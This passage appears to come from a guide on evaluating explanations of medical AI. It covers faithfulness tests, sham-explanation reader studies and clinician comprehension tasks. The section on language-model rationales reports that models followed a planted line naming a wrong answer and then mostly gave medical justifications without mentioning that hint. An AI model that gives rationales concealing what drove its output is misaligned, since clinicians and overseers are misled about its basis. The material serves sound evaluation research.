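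To check an input ranking, the evaluator can withhold a test result or replace it with a typical value. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, did this with an experimental system that diagnoses emergency patients from their records. When they withheld the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that rise in pancreatitis, accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Withholding the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. The system gives a probability for every possible diagnosis, so the evaluator can detect effects that don't change the final answer, such as a fall in probability from 0.96 to 0.60. The system takes only about two seconds per patient, so an evaluator could repeat the test for every case in a reader study.

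Withholding both enzymes together was sensible because a model that loses one may use the other, and an evaluator who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. Evaluators should remove inputs together when they carry much the same information.

### Planting a shortcut and randomizing the model

Removal only tests the inputs that the evaluator thinks of removing. Planting a shortcut avoids this problem because the evaluator already knows the basis. She trains a version of the model on scans in which almost every image of a malignant nodule has a small mark in the corner. She then adds the mark to scans of benign nodules to confirm that it raises their scores. If it does, and the heatmaps still highlight the nodules, the heatmap method cannot reveal this shortcut. The heatmap for the age-biased pneumonia model passed a weak version of this test, since it moved to the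 bones, although nothing in the picture indicated age.

The result applies to the altered model. A method that reveals an obvious mark in the corner may still miss a subtler shortcut in the product the hospital bought.

In the third test, the evaluator replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers and generates the explanation again. The explanation should change beyond recognition, because the model can no longer detect nodules. A heatmap method that mostly traces the edges in an image will produce nearly the same picture before and after the change, and the picture will look sensible because nodules have edges. That result shows the method is bad, but a method that passes isn't necessarily good, since its original heatmap may still have been wrong. The test also works for input rankings, but not for written rationales, because a language model with random parameters produces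 gibberish and would always pass.

Planting a shortcut and randomizing a model both require access to the model itself, so a hospital testing a commercial product will usually have to ask the vendor for those results. It can often run the removal test on its own, however.

### How faithful are the rationales of medical language models?

Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its output. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning, then checked the medical ones by hand. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims depended on the reasoning being true to the model.

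*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, and accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points from its original 86% to 92%.

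Afolabi and colleagues found that overall accuracy fell in all three models when a step was removed, so removal harmed slightly more answers than it improved. They conclude the opposite because they calculated the rate of improvement from the questions a model had first got wrong (8 of 100 for ChatGPT) and the rate of harm from those it had got right (the other 92).

The 10% is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. An exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a good doctor would not change her answer after losing one of them. A better test is to alter a finding so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer and rationale both change to match. The evaluator should also ask the original question several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

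In another test, whose results are harder to dismiss, the researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two almost never did. A physician reading the explanations that omitted the hint would have found a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint. In clinical use, a model may similarly adopt a suspected diagnosis from a referral letter and then justify it from the patient's symptoms.

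This version of the planted shortcut test works without access to the model. Barez and colleagues point out that it can show that a model's rationales are unfaithful, but not that they are faithful. Rationales that omit hints the model used are unfaithful, but those that mention the hints may still leave out other influences. The paper also cites other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

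Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in exam questions, for example from "acute" to "chronic" or from "reports fever" to "does not report fever". In one case, a model's rationale still discussed acute mountain sickness after the question had changed to the chronic form. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the rationale mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. In 72.9% of cases, the rationale omitted it and the answer stayed the same.

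Xu and colleagues consider 72.9% a conservative estimate, but it may well be too high, because a short rationale can reasonably leave out a detail that does not affect the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them.

Two further tests don't have this weakness. In the first, the researchers cut, deleted or altered parts of the reasoning and had the models continue from there. Accuracy barely changed in most models. In the second, nine models answered without any reasoning, and this did not lower accuracy either. However, the models could still see the question and may have solved it afresh. Most of them were also small, and the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, took part only in tests of the final answer. Newer and larger models may behave differently, particularly on cases too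 hard to solve without step-by-step reasoning.

A change in the model's answer after such an edit does not prove that the explanation is faithful. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a paper on medical models that read both images and text, warns that the model may simply be following whatever text has been inserted.

Xu and colleagues call a rationale *decorative* if it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which means that it also misdescribes what did drive the answer. A physician can still use a decorative rationale as a list of arguments for the diagnosis and check each one against the record. But this checks the diagnosis rather than how the model reached it, so she would not find out if the model had ignored the patient's age.

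### Why clinicians' approval is not a test of faithfulness

Asking experienced clinicians whether the explanations look right measures only how plausible the explanations are. A developer who makes them more plausible may also make them less faithful to the model.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It shows the ten factors, or combinations of factors, that contributed most to the dose. Some early explanations contradicted medical knowledge, for instance by listing a rise in blood glucose as a reason for less insulin. The researchers added rules that discouraged such explanations, and the share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

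These rules changed the explanations but not the model that calculates the doses. If the model did lower the dose when glucose rose, the original explanation was a valuable warning, and the improved one may hide that behaviour. The explanation method still has to fit the model's behaviour, so the loss of faithfulness may be small. He and colleagues found that a separate test of which inputs mattered overall gave broadly similar results. To check whether the explanation for an individual patient is still faithful, they would have to change that patient's glucose values and see which way the dose moved.

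### Three checks for a citation

An evaluator should check separately that a cited source exists, that it supports the claim and that it influenced the answer.

The easiest check is whether the cited source exists. Someone looks up the guideline or trial and confirms the title, authors and year. Two clinicians also read the cited passage and decide whether it establishes the claim for a patient like the one in the case. They should do this without seeing the system's final recommendation, which could sway them.

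To check whether a cited source influenced the answer, the evaluator withholds it from the system or replaces it with a passage that recommends the opposite, then asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the source. The source may still be good evidence for the recommendation, but citing it does not show where the recommendation came from.

Readers rarely make such checks themselves. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 members of the public each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

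Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, so the content of the citations affected participants' trust. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, and others have repeated this finding without the qualifications. Their direct comparison with uncited answers covers only answers whose citations the participant had checked. Random citations did not raise trust in that comparison, with an average rating of 7.55 against 7.73 for answers without citations.

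Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). "Checking" meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so even these participants may not have read the source. None of the citations influenced an answer, because the researchers ran the web search after the chatbot had replied. The relevant links would therefore have failed the third check, as would the random ones.

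People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but distrust may have been their reason for checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that participants who used the underlying evidence trusted the AI less, while those who used its explanations trusted it more. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Clinicians who already trust a tool may therefore be the least likely to discover that a citation is irrelevant.

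### Sham explanations

Even a faithful explanation does not help if clinicians respond only to its presence. Evaluators can test for this with a *sham explanation*, which, like a placebo in a drug trial, looks normal but does not belong to the output. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing an explanation only with no explanation. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of its appearance.

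A reader study with a sham explanation as a control needs three groups that all see the same outputs. One group sees no explanation, one sees the real explanation and one sees the sham. If the sham raises trust or agreement as much as the real explanation does, the effect comes from the explanation's appearance, and if only the real explanation has an effect, it comes from the content.

Some sham explanations are harder to notice than others. The simplest sham is a real explanation from another case, but if a rationale for a young woman mentions an enlarged prostate, readers will reject it without reviewing the basis for the output. The two patients should therefore be similar in age and sex and have the same output. For a heatmap, the sham can come from a randomized model. A third option is a sentence that sounds like a reason but gives none, such as "the model recommends this dose because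 the patient's data support it".

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was. All of them saw the input values, a ranking of influences and figures on the model's performance. Some also read an explanation of the prediction they were judging, while others read an explanation of a prediction from another case.

| Written explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence |
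|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| From another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Both kinds of explanation made participants slightly more confident, although the increase for the sham explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the two. These results are consistent with participants responding to the appearance of an explanation, but the study was too small to show that the content was useless. The real explanation could have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.68 to 2.28. To show that two explanations work equally well, an evaluator has to decide beforehand what difference is small enough to ignore, and recruit enough readers to rule out a larger one.

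### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

He and colleagues tested sham explanations on physicians. In their main experiment, eight physicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, then with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between stages. Three specialists provided the reference doses.

| What the physicians saw | Average error in the dose | Confidence (1 to 10) |
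|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The explanation's extra benefit for accuracy was not statistically significant. Every physician went through the stages in the same order, so practice could also explain part of the improvement.

For ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanation in the third stage with a faulty one. They re-paired the factors and their contributions at random, so that a high glucose reading might receive the contribution that belonged to the patient's weight. Experts then made sure that none of the resulting items could be right, even for a rare patient. The physicians still saw the AI's dose, and nobody told them that the explanations were faulty.

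The researchers measured the effect with a benefit score that combines dose accuracy with the physician's confidence. Each of nine ways the AI can affect a physician has its own value in the score. With faulty explanations, the benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, most of all among the four junior physicians, who had one to three years of experience.

The faulty explanations looked like the real ones, so appearance alone cannot account for the benefit of the real ones. However, this does not show that the physicians reviewed the content well. A physician who recognised an explanation as nonsense could have ignored it and used the AI's dose as before, and she should then have been about as accurate as in the second stage. If the juniors' doses became worse, some of them probably believed the faulty explanations.

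It is impossible to be sure, because the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence. A physician who spots a nonsensical explanation and becomes less confident has reacted sensibly, but her score may fall even if the dose she chooses stays the same. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy and confidence separately. The result is also only exploratory, since it comes from eight physicians and ten cases. Absurd explanations are also easier to reject than the plausible mistakes a real system might make.

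### Visible reasoning and deference

Unlike a list of contributions, a rationale reads like someone thinking. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) consider how this affects the reader. Their argument is conceptual and draws on earlier studies, and they ran no experiment of their own.

In their account, phrases in the visible reasoning such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem able to reason, and so like something people could defer to. Whether people actually defer depends on whether they also believe that the system knows more than they do. For example, people see other humans as able to reason, but they wouldn't let someone without the relevant knowledge calculate a drug dose.

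Lack and colleagues cite a study in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts, but some participants did not take this as a warning and responded that "the model must know something I don't". The reader's experience may matter here. Lack and colleagues also cite an experiment in which members of the public were more prone to automation bias when they saw explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

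Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. This goes further than their evidence, because no study they describe isolates the effect of reasoning that looks human. An evaluator could isolate this effect by giving one group of readers the reasons as a first-person train of thought and another group the same reasons as a plain list of findings for and against. Half of each group would also learn how accurate the tool is. If Lack and colleagues are right, the first-person version should increase deference mainly among readers who believe the tool is better than they are.

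They also point out that a reader may accept a wrong answer even when given a perfectly faithful explanation of how the model arrived at it.

### Right outputs with an unsound basis

An output can be right or wrong, and its basis can be sound or unsound. For the lung nodule software, this gives four types of case.

| | Sound basis | Unsound basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | The nodule is malignant, and the score rests on its ragged edge | The nodule is malignant, but the score rests on a surgical clip |
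| **Wrong output** | The nodule is benign, but the score rests on its ragged edge | The nodule is benign, and the score rests on a surgical clip |

Accuracy scores don't detect the case at the top right, because a radiologist who follows the software without looking at the heatmap is still marked correct.

Suppose a study has ten cases of each type, all with inconclusive scans, so that a radiologist without the AI could only guess. One radiologist follows every output and is correct in 20 of the 40 cases. Another examines every heatmap, follows the output if its basis is sound and guesses if it is not. She is correct in all ten cases with a sound basis and a correct output, in none of the ten with a sound basis and a wrong output, and in about half of the 20 with an unsound basis, for a total of about 20. She overrides about 5 of the 20 correct outputs and about 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so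 her discrimination is zero, the same as the first radiologist's.

The two differ only when the evaluator asks whether the basis was sound. She answers correctly in all 40 cases. He has no reason to doubt any of the outputs, so he says yes every time and is correct in 20.

In a hospital, an AI output would usually be more likely to be wrong when its basis is unsound, so a radiologist who checks the basis would be more accurate. But if every right output in a study has a sound basis and every wrong output has an unsound one, the study cannot distinguish a radiologist who reviews the basis from one who knows the diagnosis from the scan. Including right outputs with an unsound basis and wrong outputs with a sound one makes it possible to tell them apart.

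Correct outputs with an unsound basis are probably also the ones clinicians examine least. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. In the radiology experiment with GPT-4, radiologists were just as willing to follow a correct diagnosis when its rationale was flawed.

### Finding such cases in audits of decision paths

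Such cases are hard to find in ordinary test data because developers look for wrong answers. Audits that follow an AI through a patient's whole stay can supply them. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 cases from a Chinese hospital, a US hospital database and a public collection of written cases. At each point in a case, the AI received only the results available by then and had to choose tests, treatments and a plan for the patient. A language model rated the potential harm of every decision and, separately, whether it was clinically acceptable. Clinicians rated a sample of the same decisions, and the researchers used the clinicians' ratings to correct the overall figures.

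In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55.2% of the paths that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with 76.2% for the US database and 39.6% for the written cases. The three figures are not directly comparable because the researchers tested seven AI systems on the first source and only four on the others. Most failures were urgent steps the AI left out and diagnoses it settled on too early.

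An AI can make an unsafe decision along the way and still reach a final output that has a sound basis. If it overlooks a blood thinner on the first day but later diagnoses a heart attack from the right tests, the patient was in danger, but the diagnosis has a sound basis. If it diagnoses a heart attack before the test results are back and happens to be right, the basis is unsound, so only this second case belongs at the top right of the table.

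An evaluator could start with the paths that ended in an acceptable diagnosis but included a clinically unacceptable decision, which made up 24.8% in the Chinese hospital's cases. Two clinicians would then pick out the ones where the final recommendation depends on the flawed step. The readers would see the recommendation with a record of the actual path, including when each result arrived. A rationale the model wrote afterwards would be unsuitable because it might leave out the flawed step.

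Corrected errors are another source. When Chen and colleagues told the AI what was wrong, what to do instead and why, it repaired 73.6% of its first errors, compared with 24.8% when they only rejected the decision. But it also made a new, potentially unsafe decision after 30.2% of the detailed corrections and 19.7% of the plain rejections. A reader who sees that the AI has accepted a correction may check less carefully and miss a new error.

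### The ethics of sham material

A sham explanation deceives the clinicians who read it. The justification is the same as for a placebo, because without the sham a hospital might adopt an explanation that makes staff more confident but no better at catching errors. Patients in a drug trial know that they may receive a placebo, but telling clinicians that some explanations are false would make them examine every explanation more suspiciously than they would at work. A reasonable compromise, as with seeded errors, is to tell them beforehand that some details of the study will be withheld until the end. An ethics committee should approve the plan, and sham material should never be used in the care of real patients.

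Clinicians can also leave the study believing something false. The explanation system from He and colleagues has been in use at a Shanghai hospital since December 2022. A junior physician who has read shuffled explanations might apply a wrong rule about insulin to her next patient, or stop trusting a tool that works. Their article does not describe a debriefing.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the researchers made up all the AI's recommendations and explanations, and told the physicians this at the end to avoid biasing their opinion of real AI systems. A study with sham explanations needs a more specific debriefing, because the output may have been right even though the explanation was false. For each affected case, the clinicians should learn whether the output was correct, what was wrong with the explanation and what the real one looked like.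 A clinician who hears only that "the AI was wrong" about a malignant nodule with a clip next to it might conclude that the nodule was harmless.

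## Asking clinicians to show that they understand the basis

Only the question of whether the basis was sound distinguished the radiologist who examined every heatmap from the one who followed every output. But a clinician can answer that question correctly by luck, and a yes or no does not show what she thought the basis was. The six tasks in the table are more demanding. All use an invented tool that reads a hospital patient's record, rates the risk of deterioration within 24 hours as high or low, and lists the inputs that most influenced the rating.

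| Task | Question for the clinician | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Here is a new patient. Will the software rate her risk as high or low? | One point if the answer matches the software's rating, even if the rating is wrong |
| Counterfactual simulation | The software rates this patient as high risk. Would it still do so if his lactate were 1.0 instead of 3.4? | Change the value, run the software again and give one point if the answer matches the new rating |
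| Decisive input | Which input did most to produce this rating? | One point for the input whose removal changes the risk estimate most |
| Faulty input | Is any value that the software needed missing, out of date or wrong? | Share of faulty records flagged minus share of intact records flagged |
| Failure prediction | For which of these ten kinds of patient would you not trust the software? | Share of the poorly served groups named minus share of the other groups named |
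| Separate judgement | Is the rating right? Is the reason for it sound? | One mark for each answer, reported separately |

For most of these tasks, the evaluator can find the correct answer by running the software or checking its past results. Only judging whether a reason is sound requires a medical opinion.

The test still needs a separate question about whether the basis for an output is sound, because a clinician can predict the software's outputs perfectly and be a poor reviewer of them. She may know that the software will rate a man as high risk because he is 85 but not notice that his age is a bad reason in his case.

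### Where the simulation tasks come from

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed forward and counterfactual simulation as ways to measure whether people understand a model. In forward simulation, a person sees a case and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different one. They regarded these as simplified tasks, suitable for lay people when experts are hard to recruit. They thought the best evidence that a system for doctors works comes from doctors making diagnoses with it.

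Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the proposal into controlled experiments with 32 undergraduates. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. For counterfactual simulation, they saw a case, the model's output and an edited version, and predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers preferred supplying the edit to asking students to invent one because it is easier to do on a large scale.

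Two of the five explanation methods had a clear benefit in at least one test. LIME, which ranks influential inputs, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). Both results are tentative because the researchers made 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would make about one of them look significant. Practice may also have helped, since no group took the second round without explanations.

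### Correcting for guessing

Suppose the deterioration tool rates 80 of 100 patients as high risk. A clinician who always answers "high" will match it 80 times without opening a record. If clinicians score 82% without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has added 2 points, and even 84% is only 4 points better than the constant answer. A simple correction expresses each score as a share of what was left to gain:

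corrected score = (score − guessing score) / (100% − guessing score)

The corrected scores are 10% without the explanation and 20% with it. They are easier to interpret but no more precise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 82% and 84%, the evaluator would need about 5,500 independent answers in each group.

Balancing the case set helps more. Suppose clinicians correctly predict 78 of 80 high ratings and 4 of 20 low ones without the explanation, and 78 and 6 with it. On a set of 50 high and 50 low ratings, the same clinicians would score about 59% without the explanation and 64% with it. The gain rises from 2 points to 5 because the explanation helps only with low ratings, and the balanced set has more of them.

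A clinician can also predict the software's output by diagnosing the patient herself. If she and the software are each right in 90% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, her diagnosis will match the software's 82% of the time. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct positive, wrong positive, correct negative and wrong negative outputs, so that people could not score more than 50% by always giving the same prediction or by always knowing the right answer. Half of the outputs in such a set are wrong, which would distort a test of how often clinicians override the software, so the two tests need separate case sets.

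In counterfactual simulation, clinicians can answer without thinking that the output will not change, so half of the edits should reverse it, as they did in Hase and Bansal's experiments. The type of edit also matters. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers to altered general knowledge questions. Without explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the edit changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time, worse than chance, when it overturned an assumption in the question. Averaged over all seven kinds of edit, explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while people's confidence that they could predict the model rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

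Hong and Roth also had a language model make the same predictions. It agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time, so evaluators cannot use a language model in place of clinicians to test what clinicians understand.

### Explanations that give the answer away

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, people see the explanation for a case and then predict the model's output for that same case. Many explanations reveal that output. LIME shows the predicted probability, and a written rationale may end with "this patient is therefore at high risk". A clinician who reads that sentence can correctly predict "high" without understanding the basis for the output.

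Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. Some students found it hard to remember what they had learned, so clinicians should be allowed to take notes, unless the evaluator wants to test memory as well.

For counterfactual simulation, clinicians should see the explanation of the original patient's output but not of the altered patient's. Even this can give the answer away if the explanation describes a change. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians saw explanations from a real model of clinical deterioration. One explanation showed that a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, less supplied oxygen and higher blood pressure would together bring a patient's predicted risk below the threshold. Asking whether these four changes would reverse the output would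 be pointless. It would be better to ask whether a lower heart rate alone would be enough, and the evaluator can check the answer by running the model.

The same example shows why the question must be worded precisely. Less oxygen lowers the model's estimate because patients who need less oxygen tend to be healthier. A clinician who turned down the oxygen to reduce the patient's risk would have badly misunderstood the explanation. Testers should therefore ask what would change the software's output, and could then ask whether making that change would help the patient.

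Brown and colleagues measured clinicians' understanding of the model by asking whether they agreed that an explanation had improved it. They also had clinicians rank the five features that best indicated the patient's high risk, before and after each explanation. A change in ranking shows that the explanation changed how a clinician saw the patient, but not that she learned how the model works. Asking clinicians to predict the model's output (forward simulation) would not have tested their understanding in these five cases, because the model rated every patient as high risk and they could have given the same answer each time.

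Altered patient data also has to be believable. A record with a normal lactate and every other sign of severe shock may only confuse clinicians. For images, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a suitable check. Seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw two real retinal images and one generated image for up to 20 seconds and had to pick the generated one. If experts pick correctly only about a third of the time, they are guessing, and the generated images are realistic enough to use.

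### Simulation with medical AI

*GANterfactual* asked people without medical training to predict whether an AI would find pneumonia on each of 12 chest X-rays. Some saw heatmaps, while others saw altered X-rays that showed what would have changed the AI's decision. Those who saw the altered X-rays made significantly better predictions. The AI's decision depended heavily on how blurred certain areas of the lung were, which a heatmap does not show. This is the interpretability gap that Holm describes, and the prediction task detected it.

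Some tools do not give users enough information to attempt the task. CORONET, which recommends whether to admit a patient to hospital, shows each input's contribution as a bar, but its designers acknowledge in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* that this does not make the model simulatable.

In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024) tried forward simulation with 11 Alzheimer's experts in Sweden. Their model uses test results, brain scans, biomarkers, age and sex to classify people as having normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's. After studying five cases with explanations, the experts predicted the model's output for five new ones and got 35 of 55 answers right (64%). Giving the same answer every time would have scored at most 40% if the model classified all five cases correctly.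 But the experts had diagnosed the earlier patients correctly in 43 of 55 answers (78%), so they could have scored 64% by diagnosing the new patients and assuming the model would agree. The study had no group that made the predictions before seeing any explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

Free-text advice needs a different scoring rule, because nobody can predict a paragraph word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, divided each explanation of medical advice into details about the patient and suggested actions. They then generated new patients with the same details and counted how many of the suggestions reappeared in the model's advice. Between 51% and 59% did, compared with 81% to 89% in a similar test on news summaries. A clinician who took the medical explanations literally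 would therefore have expected many suggestions that the model did not make.

These figures describe the explanations of one older model, GPT-4 Turbo, rather than any reader's understanding, and the model made many mistakes when dividing up the medical explanations. Evaluators can still adapt the rule by asking clinicians to list what the advice for a new patient will contain. They should count both how much of the list appears in the advice and how much of the advice was on the list. If they counted only the first, a clinician could get full marks by writing only "see a doctor if symptoms get worse".

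Clinicians also know a lot that an explanation won't include. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which applied counterfactual simulation to language models, told participants to follow the explanation where it was relevant and to use their own knowledge for anything it left out. Clinicians may rely mostly on their own knowledge, so some of them should answer the same questions without an explanation.

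### Decisive inputs, faulty inputs and likely failures

The removal test for faithfulness also identifies the decisive input. If removing lactate lowers a risk estimate from 82% to 45%, and removing any other input leaves it at 70% or higher, lactate is the correct answer. If two inputs have nearly equal effects, either should count as correct. When the display ranks the inputs, the clinician should answer from memory or for a similar patient, because copying the top item doesn't test understanding.

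Cases work best for this test when the decisive input is not the one a doctor would expect. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas asked experts which features the model had relied on and analysed the 35 answers in which the expert had correctly predicted its output. In one Alzheimer's case, age and sex were the most influential group of inputs, and they counted against the diagnosis. One expert mentioned them, while eight named the biomarkers, which were second in influence and which any specialist would look at first. The question's wording may partly explain this, because asking what the model "relied on" invites people to name inputs that supported the diagnosis. Evaluators should ask separately which inputs raised the estimate and which lowered it.

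For the faulty-input task, the evaluator corrupts some records and confirms that each fault changes the output. A weight of 71 kg might reach the software as 17 kg, or a laboratory result might belong to another patient. A clinician who flags 12 of 20 faulty records and 4 of 20 intact ones scores 60% minus 20%, or 40 points. Clinicians can detect these faults only if the system shows the values it used. If it does not, no clinician can do the task, and the evaluator has found a defect in the product.

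Failure-prediction questions are about groups of patients, such as people on dialysis or people whose last blood test was two days ago. In the *JAMA* trial, clinicians who had understood the age-biased model should have been able to name patients aged 80 or older as a group in which it was likely to fail. The tester compares clinicians' answers with the software's measured accuracy in each group, so each group needs many past cases. With 50 patients and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points either way, so only large differences between groups can count.

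### Judging the answer and the reason separately

Before the forward simulation, Tekkesinoglu and Pudas had the same 11 experts judge five of the model's predictions. The experts first diagnosed each patient themselves, then saw the prediction and its rationale. In 71% of responses, they judged both the prediction and the rationale to be correct. In 14%, they accepted the prediction but not its rationale, and in 15% they rejected the prediction.

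All five predictions were correct, so every rejection was a mistake. Experts rejected the AI's prediction in eight of 55 responses (15%), and the article reports that eight of their 12 misdiagnoses came with a rejection. So experts rejected a prediction only when they had got the diagnosis wrong themselves. They were comparing the output with their own answer, and seeing the rationale did not correct them.

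The 71% does not measure understanding either, because an expert who approved of everything would have scored 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the figure might have been different with misclassified patients, and that the AI's explanations for those patients could still look rational.

The 14% are the most interesting responses because they concern right answers whose basis may be unsound. One expert objected, "It is MCI [mild cognitive impairment] because the gender is male?" The objection may be justified if the model had learned a quirk of its training data. But the study had no independent reference for whether each rationale was sound, so it counted good and mistaken objections the same. The reported categories also omit wrong predictions with sensible rationales. Asking separately whether the prediction is right and whether the rationale is sensible would cover all four combinations.

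### Can clinicians supply the reference answers?

An experienced clinician is the obvious choice to judge whether a reason is medically sound. In *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians independently reviewed 35 reasoning traces from a language model for maternal and child health. A *reasoning trace* is the text a model produces while working towards its answer. The table shows how many traces each clinician flagged.

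| Flaw | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reconsideration without new information | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0.222 |
| Too little reasoning | 13 | 3 | 1 | −0.017 |
| Critical information missed | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.045 |
| A finding given the wrong weight | 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.048 |
| A finding invented | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

*Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The clinicians gave the same answer about missed information for 31 of the 35 traces, but both answered "no" so often that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 31.

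Kappa can understate agreement when flaws are rare, and the study was small, with two clinician reviewers and 35 selected traces. The raw counts are still discouraging. The reviewers made nine flags in total for missed information or wrong weight, and no flag was made by both. They agreed only modestly on repeated reconsideration, even though the instructions defined it as at least three redundant passes. They could also see an automatic verdict on whether each answer was correct, which may have influenced what they looked for.

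If an evaluator had used the first clinician's opinion as the answer key, the second would have found none of the three traces with missed information. A test that a second clinician fails in this way is a poor measure of clinicians' understanding. Evaluators should use the model's behaviour or a deliberately introduced flaw as the reference wherever they can.

If judging a reason requires a medical opinion, several clinicians should judge it independently, after practising on shared examples and without knowing whether the output was right. The test can then use the cases on which nearly all of them agree. Excluding the disputed cases makes the test easier than real practice, so the evaluator should also report how many were excluded.

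### Do these tasks predict real decisions?

The main objection is that a clinician who can answer questions about an explanation may still ignore it when treating a patient. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with members of the public and a simulated AI that judged whether meals exceeded a given fat content. The AI explained its judgements by showing either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

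In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a test called forward simulation. They were right 64% of the time, whether the explanation used similar meals or ingredients. In another, people made the decision themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation. When the advice was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredients, a 15-point difference that did not appear in the forward simulation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

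They propose that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it to save effort. This is plausible, and busy clinicians have even more reason to skip the explanation.

However, the prediction task was a weak test of understanding. Participants could see the true fat content of each meal, and the AI was right about 75% of them. Someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would give the true answer would have scored about 75%, well above the 64% that participants achieved. A set of meals on which the AI was right half the time might have revealed a difference between the explanations. In these experiments, one forward simulation task failed to predict decisions. That is reason enough not to rely on such a task alone, but it does not show that understanding is irrelevant to decisions.

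The tasks in this section don't have to predict clinicians' decisions to be useful. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, treats faithfulness, comprehension and patient benefit as different properties, and warns against using evidence of one in place of the others. When a decision task shows that clinicians miss wrong outputs, the tasks in this section help to show why.

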